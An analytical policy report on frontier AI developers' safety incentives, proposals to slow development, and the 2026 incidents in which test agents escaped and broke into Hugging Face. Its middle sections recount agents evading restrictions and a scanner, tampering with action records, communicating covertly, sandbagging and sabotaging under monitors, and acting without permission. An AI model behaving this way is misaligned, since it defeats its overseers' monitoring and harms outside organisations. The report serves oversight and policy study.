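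Customers reward the safety they can see. A bank will notice if an AI agent deletes its files, but it can't tell whether a developer has cut a yearly risk of catastrophe from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. A developer's reputation also depends on the safety people can see. Staff are better placed to notice a hidden danger, and a public resignation can embarrass a company, as Jacob Coxon's did. But employees who hold shares may lose money if their employer slows down.

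Governments can fine developers before a disaster happens, but the maximum fines vary widely. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53, so a single fine would do little to deter a company that saves $1 billion a year by neglecting safety. The EU can fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in turnover, the maximum is $1.5 billion.

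Executives also have lives and families to lose. The liability calculation leaves this out, so it probably understates how much they want to avoid extinction. However, an executive who believes a rival will build the same system anyway may not feel any safer if they stop.

### The calls to slow down

If caution puts a developer at a disadvantage because its rivals are less cautious, an obvious solution is for all of them to slow down together. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposes doing this in three steps. First, outside evaluators would get employee-like access to each frontier company to check its safety practices and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

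Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to let in outside evaluators as well, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", according to IBTimes Australia's *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also endorsed a variation of the proposal, according to Miller (2026), *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying it would let China get ahead.

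If outside evaluators let a company see that its rivals are taking precautions, it has less reason to fear that its own precautions will make it lose the race. Knowing more about rivals increases the danger in the race model, but that knowledge is of their capabilities, while the evaluators would mainly check safety.

Verification is harder between countries. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* (2026) points out that the 1963 test-ban treaty covered only the nuclear tests that other countries could detect from a distance. A data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where an AI is answering users' questions.

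### Would an agreement be legal?

Companies that agree to slow down AI development risk breaking US antitrust law. The Sherman Act restricts agreements between competitors, and a court could treat an agreement to slow down as a deal to limit output or slow innovation, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. The law firm adds that existing legal protections for joint research only partly cover such agreements. A company can usually delay its own model without this legal risk, but then it alone bears the losses from the delay.

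Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver that would let competitors discuss joint limits. InfoCom, a Greek technology news site, reported that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, doesn't think they need one. Their disagreement may be partly about what the companies want to discuss, since sharing a method for testing models is much easier to defend in court than agreeing on when to release them. Lawmakers, regulators and some smaller companies worry that a waiver would strengthen the largest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

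OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning a joint standards body. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) describes it as modelled on FINRA, the body through which the US securities industry regulates brokers. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. FINRA, by contrast, answers to a federal regulator, and most US brokers have to join it. A voluntary body can't stop a developer from staying outside and moving faster.

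Google's participation and Hassabis's endorsement commit Google DeepMind to less than Anthropic has promised. Google has also signed the voluntary White House accord on AI, along with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. The signatories agreed to hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

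### The proposals of 30 November

Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November 2026, focused on legislation. Frontier companies would have to assess each new model's risks when they start training it, start using it internally and release it. Regulators could block any of these steps if the risk was unacceptable. A model much more capable than its predecessors couldn't help build its successors for an initial 60 to 90 days, except for safety work. Amodei wants binding rules because a single company that ignores voluntary ones could endanger the public, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

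Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks and adopted a waiting period of its own. But that waiting period is only 14 days, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI*, a technology newsletter. This is less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei wants the law to impose on everyone. The race model would predict a gap like this, since a longer delay puts a company at less of a disadvantage when its rivals have to wait too. The gap could also reflect caution about an untested rule, and Amodei calls the voluntary measures experiments.

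OpenAI published its own proposal a few hours later. *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that they have adequate safeguards before their models pass an agreed capability threshold. With shared standards, a company wouldn't fall behind for taking more precautions. OpenAI gives its own pause in training after the year's incidents as an example of this disadvantage, because it had to decide without knowing whether other labs applied comparable standards.

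The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits. OpenAI suggests measuring capability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that these scores are hard to compare between labs and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Outsiders can't verify the figures OpenAI has published. Better capability figures without enforceable limits could make things worse if rivals respond to such information as the race model predicts.

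Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed banning AI that is too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei thinks a full pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

### Are the warnings good for business?

Other critics think the calls for caution serve the companies that make them. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, accused Amodei of trying to form a "cartel". Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) argues that large companies can easily absorb the fixed cost of audits and start-ups can't. A $50 million audit, for example, would take 0.1% of revenue at a company with $50 billion in revenue, but half at one with $100 million. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the smaller developer Cohere, has argued that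 the leading labs could protect their position by writing the rules for everyone else.

Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) calls it raising rivals' costs when a company accepts a burden and then asks the state to impose it on competitors, who may find it heavier. Critics also question how independent the evaluators are. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* points out that METR gets some funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. The magazine also reports that Anthropic is paying another evaluator, Accenture, $1 billion over five years.

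Several details of Amodei's second essay weaken the charge. He wants the law to apply only to frontier companies, which would exempt most start-ups, though not one about to catch up with them. Townhall had complained that his first essay ignored product liability. In the second, he defends existing liability law and says that complying with AI regulations shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits. A company that wanted rules only for its own protection would have little reason to ask for that.

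The suspicion about share sales is harder to settle. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei published his first essay, which makes it easier to suspect that his warning was marketing. But frightening investors and lawmakers could hurt the sale. CNBC reported before the sale that Anthropic's filing would list a backlash against AI as a risk. Altman, who gave similar warnings, called a share sale by OpenAI in 2026 "ill-advised" because of safety concerns. Anthropic's share price rose about 8% in early trading after the second essay, according to Parekh, but we can't tell from that whether investors liked the delay, the proposed rules or something else.

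A sincere warning can also be profitable. The economist Bruce Yandle described regulations that win support from both "Baptists", who want them on moral grounds, and "bootleggers", who make money from them. Il Foglio suggests that Amodei is both. If so, his commercial motive is a good reason to let someone else write the rules, but it doesn't show that the danger isn't real. Il Foglio's other objection bears more directly on whether it is. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the internet, and Il Foglio complains that he doesn't explain how he arrived at this forecast.

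## What did developers do before and after the serious incidents of 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI staff had noticed signs of trouble at least three times in the seven weeks before the break-in, and each time testing continued or soon resumed. Afterwards, OpenAI shut down the model mainly responsible, let outside investigators examine some of its records, and paused training twice.

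The break-in killed nobody, and Booth (2026) notes in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that its immediate consequences were limited. The year's events therefore show how developers respond to warnings, which may differ from how they would respond to a catastrophe. They are still worth studying because outsiders rarely learn what people inside a frontier developer knew when they decided to continue.

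### Escapes before July

Anthropic gave an early public warning in April, when it described a test in which a researcher challenged an early version of its Mythos model to escape an isolated system and send back a message. The model succeeded and emailed the researcher, according to Booth. It then took what Anthropic called "additional, more concerning actions", according to Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*.

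OpenAI had similar trouble with a model designed to work by itself for very long periods. It told the model to post the results of one task only on Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the task's public instructions called for results on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The model followed the public instructions and spent an hour finding a way past the restrictions that should have stopped it. Earlier models had given up at that point. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but other people had already copied the technique, and six later record-breaking entries cited it.

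In another task, the model tried to obtain other systems' private answers. When a scanner blocked its first attempt, the model disguised a login credential to get it past the scanner.

OpenAI stopped internal use of the model and turned these failures into new tests. It also trained the model to remember its instructions over long sessions and added a monitor that judges a whole session instead of one action at a time. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI rated everything they missed as low-severity. In one of the missed cases, the model tried to kill every program it had permission to stop on a machine, but the command happened to time out. The low rating may be fair, since the command could have affected only that machine, but no safeguard stopped it.

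OpenAI then restored limited access. On 20 July it published an account of what had happened, presenting it as support for iterative deployment. The same day, its investigators found evidence that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

The new monitoring didn't cover the system where the next failure happened. An OpenAI staff member told Booth that the company carefully monitors the agents its employees use for internal work, but runs models under evaluation on a separate system that it doesn't monitor by default. According to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki's account in The Next Web, the model that escaped had no such monitoring because OpenAI underestimated what it could do. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes that model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the company's public models. The similarity in size may have made it seem less dangerous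 than it was.

### The staff warnings

The New York Times reported on 29 September 2026 that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months before the break-in, worried that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said OpenAI added no further security measures. Marcus (2026) reproduces the opening of the Times article in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*.

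The newspaper saw the messages, so there is good evidence that the employees gave a warning. The claim that nothing changed comes from the employees, who spoke anonymously. Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI industry, calls for the managers to be replaced. The evidence he reproduces isn't enough to support that, because it doesn't show how many other warnings executives received that spring or whether they acted on those. Still, these employees had identified the weakness that later mattered rather than raising only a general worry about safety.

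### Seven weeks of decisions

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) gives the company's own account of what it saw and did. In *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) use this account to argue that OpenAI's managers repeatedly failed to act. The table combines the two.

| Date | What OpenAI saw | What it did |
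|---|---|---|
| 26 May | An agent was using an improvised message board, and agents were reaching the internet against the rules | Shut nothing down |
| 27 June | A security alert led back to a test of hacking ability | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
| 5 July | Agents had gained administrator control of an internal system | Took the system offline, fixed the known weaknesses and restarted the tests on 7 July |
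| 19 July | A further alert pointed to the same kind of test | Began stopping the tests that day |
| 20 July | Evidence linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in | Told Hugging Face and blocked the test completely |
| 25 July | The investigation was still under way | Stopped all training and use of the main model involved |

On 27 June, responders were looking at an alert from a test that was supposed to involve hacking, which may have made it look like a false alarm. Hindsight also makes such signs look clearer than they were. Judging the decision fairly would require knowing how many similar alerts had been harmless. If 99 out of 100 were, stopping the test would usually have looked like a waste of time, but it could still have been the right policy if the hundredth was bad enough.

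The restart on 7 July is harder to defend. By then OpenAI knew that its agents had taken control of one of its own systems. It had fixed the weaknesses it found, but the agents got back on the internet within minutes of midnight on 8 July (UTC), through a flaw OpenAI didn't know about. The leaders responsible for incident response hadn't understood that the agents were communicating with one another, or why it mattered. According to Nguyen and colleagues, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and 700 took part in the break-in.

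The count of 64 days runs from the first warning to 29 July, when OpenAI shut down the last running copy of the model. Ending the count there is a little harsh on OpenAI, which had begun stopping the tests on 19 July, after 54 days. The alert that day came at 12:03 and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37, so the company could act within six hours. The agents got much deeper into OpenAI's own systems during those hours, which may have made the decision to stop easier.

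OpenAI has conceded that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response" (Metz and Stone, *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*). Sabin (2026) writes more bluntly in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the company missed and failed to act on several warning signs.

### Who found out, and when

Hugging Face discovered the attack before OpenAI did and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected, according to Fortune (2026). On 20 July it told Hugging Face who was responsible, and on 21 July it told the public.

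Tom's Hardware, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI told Hugging Face roughly ten days after the attack began. OpenAI says it told the company the same day it made the connection. If so, almost all of the delay came from poor detection rather than secrecy.

Hugging Face had to contain the attack without knowing where it came from. It first tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's Fable 5, but the model's safeguards against misuse failed to recognise that Hugging Face was defending itself, according to Formosa Deportiva's *New details in the OpenAI Hugging Face hack*, a copy of a CNBC report. This slowed Hugging Face down, and it used a Chinese model instead.

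OpenAI took longer to disclose some other incidents. The Straits Times' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher, found that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and probed the site as early as 13 May. He and other researchers found no evidence that this earlier probing led to a breach. OpenAI said it had already disclosed the 13 May event. Its August report did so 105 days after the event, but researchers said the activity went beyond what the report described.

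Outsiders have also linked OpenAI's agents to activity at a dormant German wiki and at RubyGems, a site that distributes software packages. OpenAI acknowledged some of the incidents only after others had reported them. This weakens the case for relying on developers to announce their own near misses, because even a developer willing to disclose them may not have noticed what its agents did.

According to Booth, the law didn't require OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face break-in. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply only to incidents that risk harm on the scale of what California defines as a catastrophe. Alex Bores, who sponsored the New York law, says the version that legislators originally passed would have covered the break-in, and he blames lobbying by OpenAI and others for the change. He has an interest in defending his own bill, but the high threshold does make it harder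 to learn from near misses. A near miss does little damage, so whether it gets reported depends on somebody's estimate of what could have happened.

### The outside investigation and the dismissals

When OpenAI disclosed the break-in, it gave few details and said it would share more after its investigation, Business Standard reported. Its president, Greg Brockman, avoided reporters' questions about the incident at a media event on 23 July, and the company promised a technical report the next day, according to Fortune (2026). By 29 July, OpenAI (2026) had announced that METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, would assess the agents' behaviour.

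Two METR employees and Redwood's chief scientist spent a total of six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own report. It says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the investigators' conclusions, except where the report notes a removal.

Their investigation was independent but narrow. According to Redwood Research, which also published it, the investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, so it left out the warnings of May. Nguyen and colleagues point out that it also didn't assess how effective OpenAI's safeguards or planned fixes were. OpenAI's technical report focused on technical lessons and left the company's handling of such incidents to a separate review. The two documents explain the agents' behaviour much better than the managers'.

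METR wants future investigators to also examine whether a model learned to misbehave in particular training runs, and whether the developer's fixes would address the cause. This work could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

In early October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, two of whom had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the three say OpenAI punished them for speaking openly about safety or working with outside researchers. OpenAI says they broke clear rules on handling sensitive information, and that it remains committed to outside evaluators. Balesni denies ever sharing the company's intellectual property.

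Without the evidence behind the dismissals, outsiders can't tell who is right. Even if OpenAI's account is correct, the dismissals could make other employees more reluctant to talk to outside investigators. The three researchers say this is already happening among their former colleagues.

### Two pauses and a cancelled release

OpenAI's first pause affected reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for good results. On 18 August the company said it had paused about two weeks of this work on models it meant to deploy and had put its largest frontier training run on hold. It also said it would rewrite its *Preparedness Framework*.

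The break-in was only one of the reasons. OpenAI had also found preliminary evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" threshold for hacking ability, and the company said the risks of developing and testing models internally were growing as the models became more capable. The model mainly responsible for the break-in was a prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, and a policy that focuses on release can easily fail to cover such a model.

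OpenAI also made monitoring compulsory for reinforcement learning on its most capable models. The new system is designed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour, and adds about 20% to the computing needed, according to The Next Web. Training on the same computers would therefore take about 20% longer, which gives developers a commercial reason to leave such monitoring off.

The second pause followed an incident on 20 September, when an agent used a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions to ask a public chatbot a question. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, a broad response given that the harm was far smaller than in July. The company had just spent two months strengthening the restrictions that the agent got past.

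Later that month, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told The Wall Street Journal that the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had done, and more likely to go ahead without permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. thezvi, who quotes her, credits OpenAI for both the decision and publicising it. Altman described the cancellation as a normal part of business, saying users wouldn't have liked the model.

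OpenAI probably gave up less in the cancellation than it seems, because GPT-6 Astra had been out for less than a month and the company hoped to train later models from the same base. OpenAI deserves some credit for acting on a bad test result, but this doesn't show that it would hold back a dangerous model that was much better than anything its rivals had.

### Other developers

Anthropic's tests, like OpenAI's, reached real systems. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured evaluations, some as far back as April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). It found these breaches only after OpenAI's incident, so the earliest may have gone unnoticed for about three months, longer than the seven weeks between OpenAI's first warning and the Hugging Face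 break-in.

Sabin mentions a similar breach at Meta. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has published a report on unsanctioned behaviour by agents during cyber tests. The institute doesn't sell a frontier model, so if its own testing had the same weakness, commercial pressure can't be the whole explanation. Anyone who runs capable agents may underestimate what those agents can reach.

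By the end of November, both leading companies had changed how they train their models. Anthropic had introduced a waiting period, and OpenAI had banned live internet access during training. These measures address different dangers, so they don't show which company is more careful. Incident counts don't show this either. OpenAI's record is longer partly because outsiders have searched for traces of its agents and investigators have read some of its internal records. A developer that examined its own tests less closely could have fewer known incidents and be less safe.

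### Memory, complacency or incentives?

Some of these events fit the psychology of near misses well. OpenAI's models had escaped before without doing much damage, and the staff member who spoke to Booth said the company always tried to patch the weaknesses the models had used. People respond this way when they see a near miss as a problem solved. An organisation that saw each escape as a disaster that almost happened would also have asked whether it could patch weaknesses as fast as the agents found them.

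Altman said in late July that this was the first security incident he had felt "very viscerally", although OpenAI had been writing about dangerous hacking ability for years. We would expect this gap between knowing about a danger and feeling it from the research on experience. The same day, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", though some of them must have been worried well before July.

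Poor memory doesn't explain everything. OpenAI remembered the detailed lessons it drew from the long-running model well enough to publish them, but failed to apply them to models under evaluation. The events of one year also can't test disaster myopia. That test will come if OpenAI has a few quiet years and somebody then proposes saving the 20%.

Complacency is a good explanation for June and early July. Unauthorised internet access should have alarmed staff, but those who traced it to a familiar test could treat it as a known quirk. Leaders didn't know what the message board meant, which is a clear example of structural secrecy and better evidence than the safety staff resignations that Barkett and colleagues relied on.

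Even so, the comparison with NASA has limits. Its engineers grew used to damaged seals over several years of flights, while OpenAI made its decisions within a few weeks. Someone on call who misjudges one alert may simply have made a mistake. Barkett and colleagues' test also gives a mixed result. OpenAI's rules on monitoring and internet access became stricter after new safety information, as they should at a company that is learning, but the dismissals look more like drift if the researchers' account is right.

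If the Times' account is accurate, commercial incentives best explain the executives' answer to the two employees. Managers understood that monitoring was a concern and put the release date first. But a release date can't directly explain why OpenAI failed to monitor a prototype it never meant to sell. Commercial pressure could have contributed indirectly, by leaving staff too little time to build monitoring for every kind of test.

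The pauses are harder to explain by a simple race, because OpenAI stopped work that its rivals could continue, and no law required it to. However, by September it had strong selfish reasons for caution, since another break-in would have damaged its reputation and attracted more attention from regulators. OpenAI also asked for international standards on when development should slow or stop, which would reduce the disadvantage of stopping alone.

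All three explanations predict that staff would let the tests continue on 27 June, so the decision isn't evidence for one over the others. A record of what people believed at the time would help. Someone who thought the danger was tiny was complacent or misled by experience, whereas someone who thought it was serious but feared missing a deadline was responding to incentives. Even perfect records from OpenAI would cover only one company in one year. Its models were also becoming more capable throughout, so the danger would have grown even if nobody's attitude had changed.

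### Loss of control, poor security or poor management?

AI safety researchers mostly see the break-in as a warning about alignment. The agents pursued a goal nobody had intended, and some tried to hide their cheating by tampering with records of their actions. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, asked Booth what to expect from much more powerful models if this one couldn't be contained. OpenAI partly agrees, and concluded that alignment had failed as much as security, according to CyberScoop.

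Many security specialists see a more ordinary security failure. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI contractor who has audited systems of the kind used in nuclear plants, told Booth that such software barriers are notoriously insecure. Nuclear plants often physically disconnect critical systems from the internet. OpenAI's test environment was never fully isolated because it was connected to a service for downloading software.

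Nguyen and colleagues blame OpenAI's management. They object to the word "rogue" because it makes the agents sound responsible for decisions that people made. OpenAI chose to loosen the rules for certain work, left the tests running after an alert and restarted them after a serious compromise. Nguyen and colleagues also say there is no evidence that the agents couldn't be controlled. The Federal Trade Commission, a Senate subcommittee and several state attorneys general are investigating, and Nguyen and colleagues fear that a focus on the agents' behaviour will give OpenAI a ready-made defence.

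OpenAI's own experiments give both critics some support. The company found that its agents' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software used in its public product. An automatic review system would also have flagged many of the dangerous actions. OpenAI already had these safeguards but had left them off during the test to measure the model's full ability.

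But a hundredfold reduction may not be enough. Suppose 10% of agents would attack infrastructure without those safeguards and 0.1% would do so with them. Among 1,200 agents, the expected number of attackers falls from 120 to about one. If the agents act independently:

Chance that at least one attacks = 1 − 0.999^1,200 ≈ 70%

These agents shared what they found, so if one found a way out, all the others could learn it. For this reason, people who worry about alignment don't think a better-run test would fully solve the problem, though good security would still reduce the danger by catching the agent that tried to get out.

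In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) say known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, and they want companies to be liable for what their agents do. They also accept that controlling more capable agents is an unsolved research problem. Though known for their scepticism about AI catastrophe, they admit they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

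These readings are largely compatible. Poor alignment can explain why the agents tried to get out, poor security why they succeeded, and poor management why the tests were still running. The harder disagreement is about whether developers will get more warnings before something irreversible happens. Kapoor and Narayanan take some comfort that the agents' behaviour became obvious while they were still far from causing serious harm and bad at covering their tracks. If that pattern holds, more warnings will come first. One of the investigators who worked at OpenAI, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls the attack a major warning shot and thinks it might be the last one we get. The September incident was milder and OpenAI caught it, which slightly favours the hopeful view, but an agent that had learned to hide wouldn't have shown up in the record.

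## How much risk have developers said they will accept?

By the end of 2025, no leading developer had published a probability of catastrophe that it would refuse to exceed. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) checked twelve companies' frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* and found that none stated a risk tolerance as both a probability and a severity. The companies describe disasters they want to prevent and AI abilities that call for extra safeguards. They promise to make the remaining risk "acceptable" or to "sufficiently minimize" it, and decide for themselves what those words mean.

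### What the five frameworks promise

The table compares the 2025 frameworks of five developers, using the wording collected by METR and by Stelling and colleagues.

| Developer | What triggers extra safeguards | How it describes acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "High" or "Critical" ability in biology and chemistry, hacking, or improving AI itself | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
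| Anthropic (version 2.2) | Significant help for people with basic technical training to make and use CBRN weapons, among other abilities | Safeguards should bring risk "to acceptable levels" |
| Google DeepMind (version 3.0) | "Critical Capability Levels" for misuse, AI research and misalignment | The levels mark a "heightened risk of severe harm", which it doesn't define |
| Meta | Ability to "uniquely enable" one of the disaster scenarios it lists | Safeguards should bring risk down to "moderate levels" |
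| xAI | Thresholds for malicious use and loss of control that it "may utilize" | It may shut a system down if the risks are "material and unjustifiable" |

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3, which dropped its unconditional pledge to pause and introduced Risk Reports. OpenAI has been rewriting its framework since August 2026, and Axios reported that most of the existing document dates to 2023. In November, OpenAI described a new process that requires a safety review before a model moves from sealed-off research to use by employees, and another before release. Reviewers ask whether the combined protections are "sufficient" for what the model can do and reach, but OpenAI didn't attach a probability to that standard.

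The companies also differ in how clearly they say who makes the decision. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the result. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 left the decision to an unnamed "appropriate corporate governance body", as quoted by Collman, Rogero and Brewer in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. Only Anthropic described in detail an executive role responsible for risk. At most of the twelve companies, Stelling and colleagues couldn't tell who had the final say or a veto, and seven frameworks gave internal auditors no role.

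### Why a capability threshold is only an implicit limit

Because a capability threshold describes only what a model can do, getting from it to a risk tolerance takes several more numbers. Suppose a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, and 20 people a year try to use it for an attack. If 1 in 100 of them gets past the safeguards, and 1 in 100 of those succeeds:

Chance of an attack ≈ 20 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 0.2% a year

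If the safeguards fail 1 time in 10 instead, the chance is about 2% a year. The model has the same abilities in both cases, so it crosses the same threshold. A company that would release it in the first case but not the second has an implicit risk tolerance somewhere between 0.2% and 2% a year, even if nobody there has written it down.

Stelling and colleagues prefer explicit tolerances because outsiders struggle to scrutinise a limit that they have to infer from a company's choice of safeguards, and may not notice when the company relaxes it. Outsiders could spot a change in xAI's framework because the draft had contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the ones for hacking, and xAI published the final version in August without those thresholds.

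Some companies have specified a level of harm but not the probability of it they would accept. xAI's framework sets this level for misuse at more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, and OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries. A reader can't tell whether xAI would accept a 1% yearly chance of 100 deaths or only a one-in-a-million chance.

Google DeepMind's threshold for CBRN weapons comes closer in form. It refers to additional "expected harm at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI, and expected harm combines probability with severity. But the company doesn't say how much additional harm it means. It also sets no acceptance criteria for misalignment, because it considers its thresholds for that danger exploratory.

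A threshold that includes a number isn't necessarily a limit on risk. OpenAI defines one version of "Critical" self-improvement as producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. This is easier to check than a phrase like "meaningful assistance", but it measures the speed of research, not the chance that anyone gets hurt.

### How OpenAI applied its threshold to Astra

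GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at its Critical level. On 7 August 2026, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached that level for hacking. The *Preparedness Framework* requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

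OpenAI applied its strictest security rules to Astra and kept many training and testing jobs paused until they met those rules, while other jobs continued. It is hard to say whether this broke the framework, because OpenAI had said only that it couldn't rule out the Critical level, and the framework lets development resume once OpenAI has written its own standard.

On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the finding in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had built a chain of attacks that started from a single web page, broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the host computer. It had also found and used two previously unknown flaws during a benchmark test. In the same announcement, OpenAI judged that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It released the model two days later, 27 days after the first warning, and initially gave only a small group of testers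 access to the most advanced hacking abilities.

OpenAI did publish evidence for this judgement. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. In other tests, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried this in 56% of tests, and Astra never did.

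These are large improvements, but OpenAI hadn't published a minimum passing score, so outsiders can't tell whether it would have held Astra back at 85%, or whether 91.5% was already worse than it had hoped. Refusals are also only one layer of protection. Separate classifiers check for misuse, so the remaining 8.5% isn't the share of attacks that would succeed. The framework doesn't require a particular success rate for any layer or for all of them together.

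OpenAI acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected and could sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, however, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

To see why both findings matter, suppose the old model misbehaves in 10 of every 10,000 tasks and the monitor misses 10% of those cases. If the new model misbehaves half as often but the monitor misses 30%:

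Old model: 10 × 0.1 = 1 undetected case

New model: 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 undetected cases

The new model behaves better, but more of its misbehaviour goes undetected. These figures are invented, and OpenAI found the evasion mainly when it asked the model to evade monitoring, so Astra may well be safer overall. But a drop in flags is weaker evidence of better behaviour when the model is also better at avoiding flags. "Sufficiently minimize" does not specify how much a model's behaviour must improve to make up for weaker monitoring.

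According to InfoCom, OpenAI proposed at the end of November that the criteria for passing the first of its suggested industry-wide capability limits should focus on whether developers can still monitor their models. With Astra, monitoring had become harder. OpenAI also argued that society should decide how far AI may surpass human intelligence, but had itself decided how much risk was acceptable in releasing Astra.

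The threshold did make a difference, because OpenAI began tightening controls before it was sure that Astra had reached Critical. A capability threshold can work well as a warning, but developers can't use it to decide when the danger has fallen far enough to proceed.

### How small additions become a large risk

Some developers judge a model by its marginal risk, the danger it adds to a chosen baseline. OpenAI's High threshold for biological weapons compares a model with the tools available in 2021, so a rival's newer chatbot doesn't lower the marginal risk of OpenAI's model. However, OpenAI and Anthropic wrote clauses that let them relax safeguards after a rival's release. Anthropic argued in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy that in such a case "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small".

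This can be sensible, because if anyone can already download an equally dangerous model, withholding a second one prevents few attacks and denies its benefits to everyone else. It becomes a problem when several developers reason this way at once.

Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack is 0.1%, and releasing either of two new models would raise it to 1%. Because an attacker needs only one of them, releasing both would raise it only slightly more, to 1.1%.

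Risk each developer adds, if the other releases anyway = 1.1% − 1% = 0.1 percentage points

Risk they add together = 1.1% − 0.1% = 1 percentage point

Each developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, even though together they have made the attack eleven times as likely. Their two contributions add up to only a fifth of the increase, and neither company takes responsibility for the rest.

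The same thing can happen over a series of releases. Suppose each new model may add up to a fifth to whatever the risk is at the time, and five developers release four models each:

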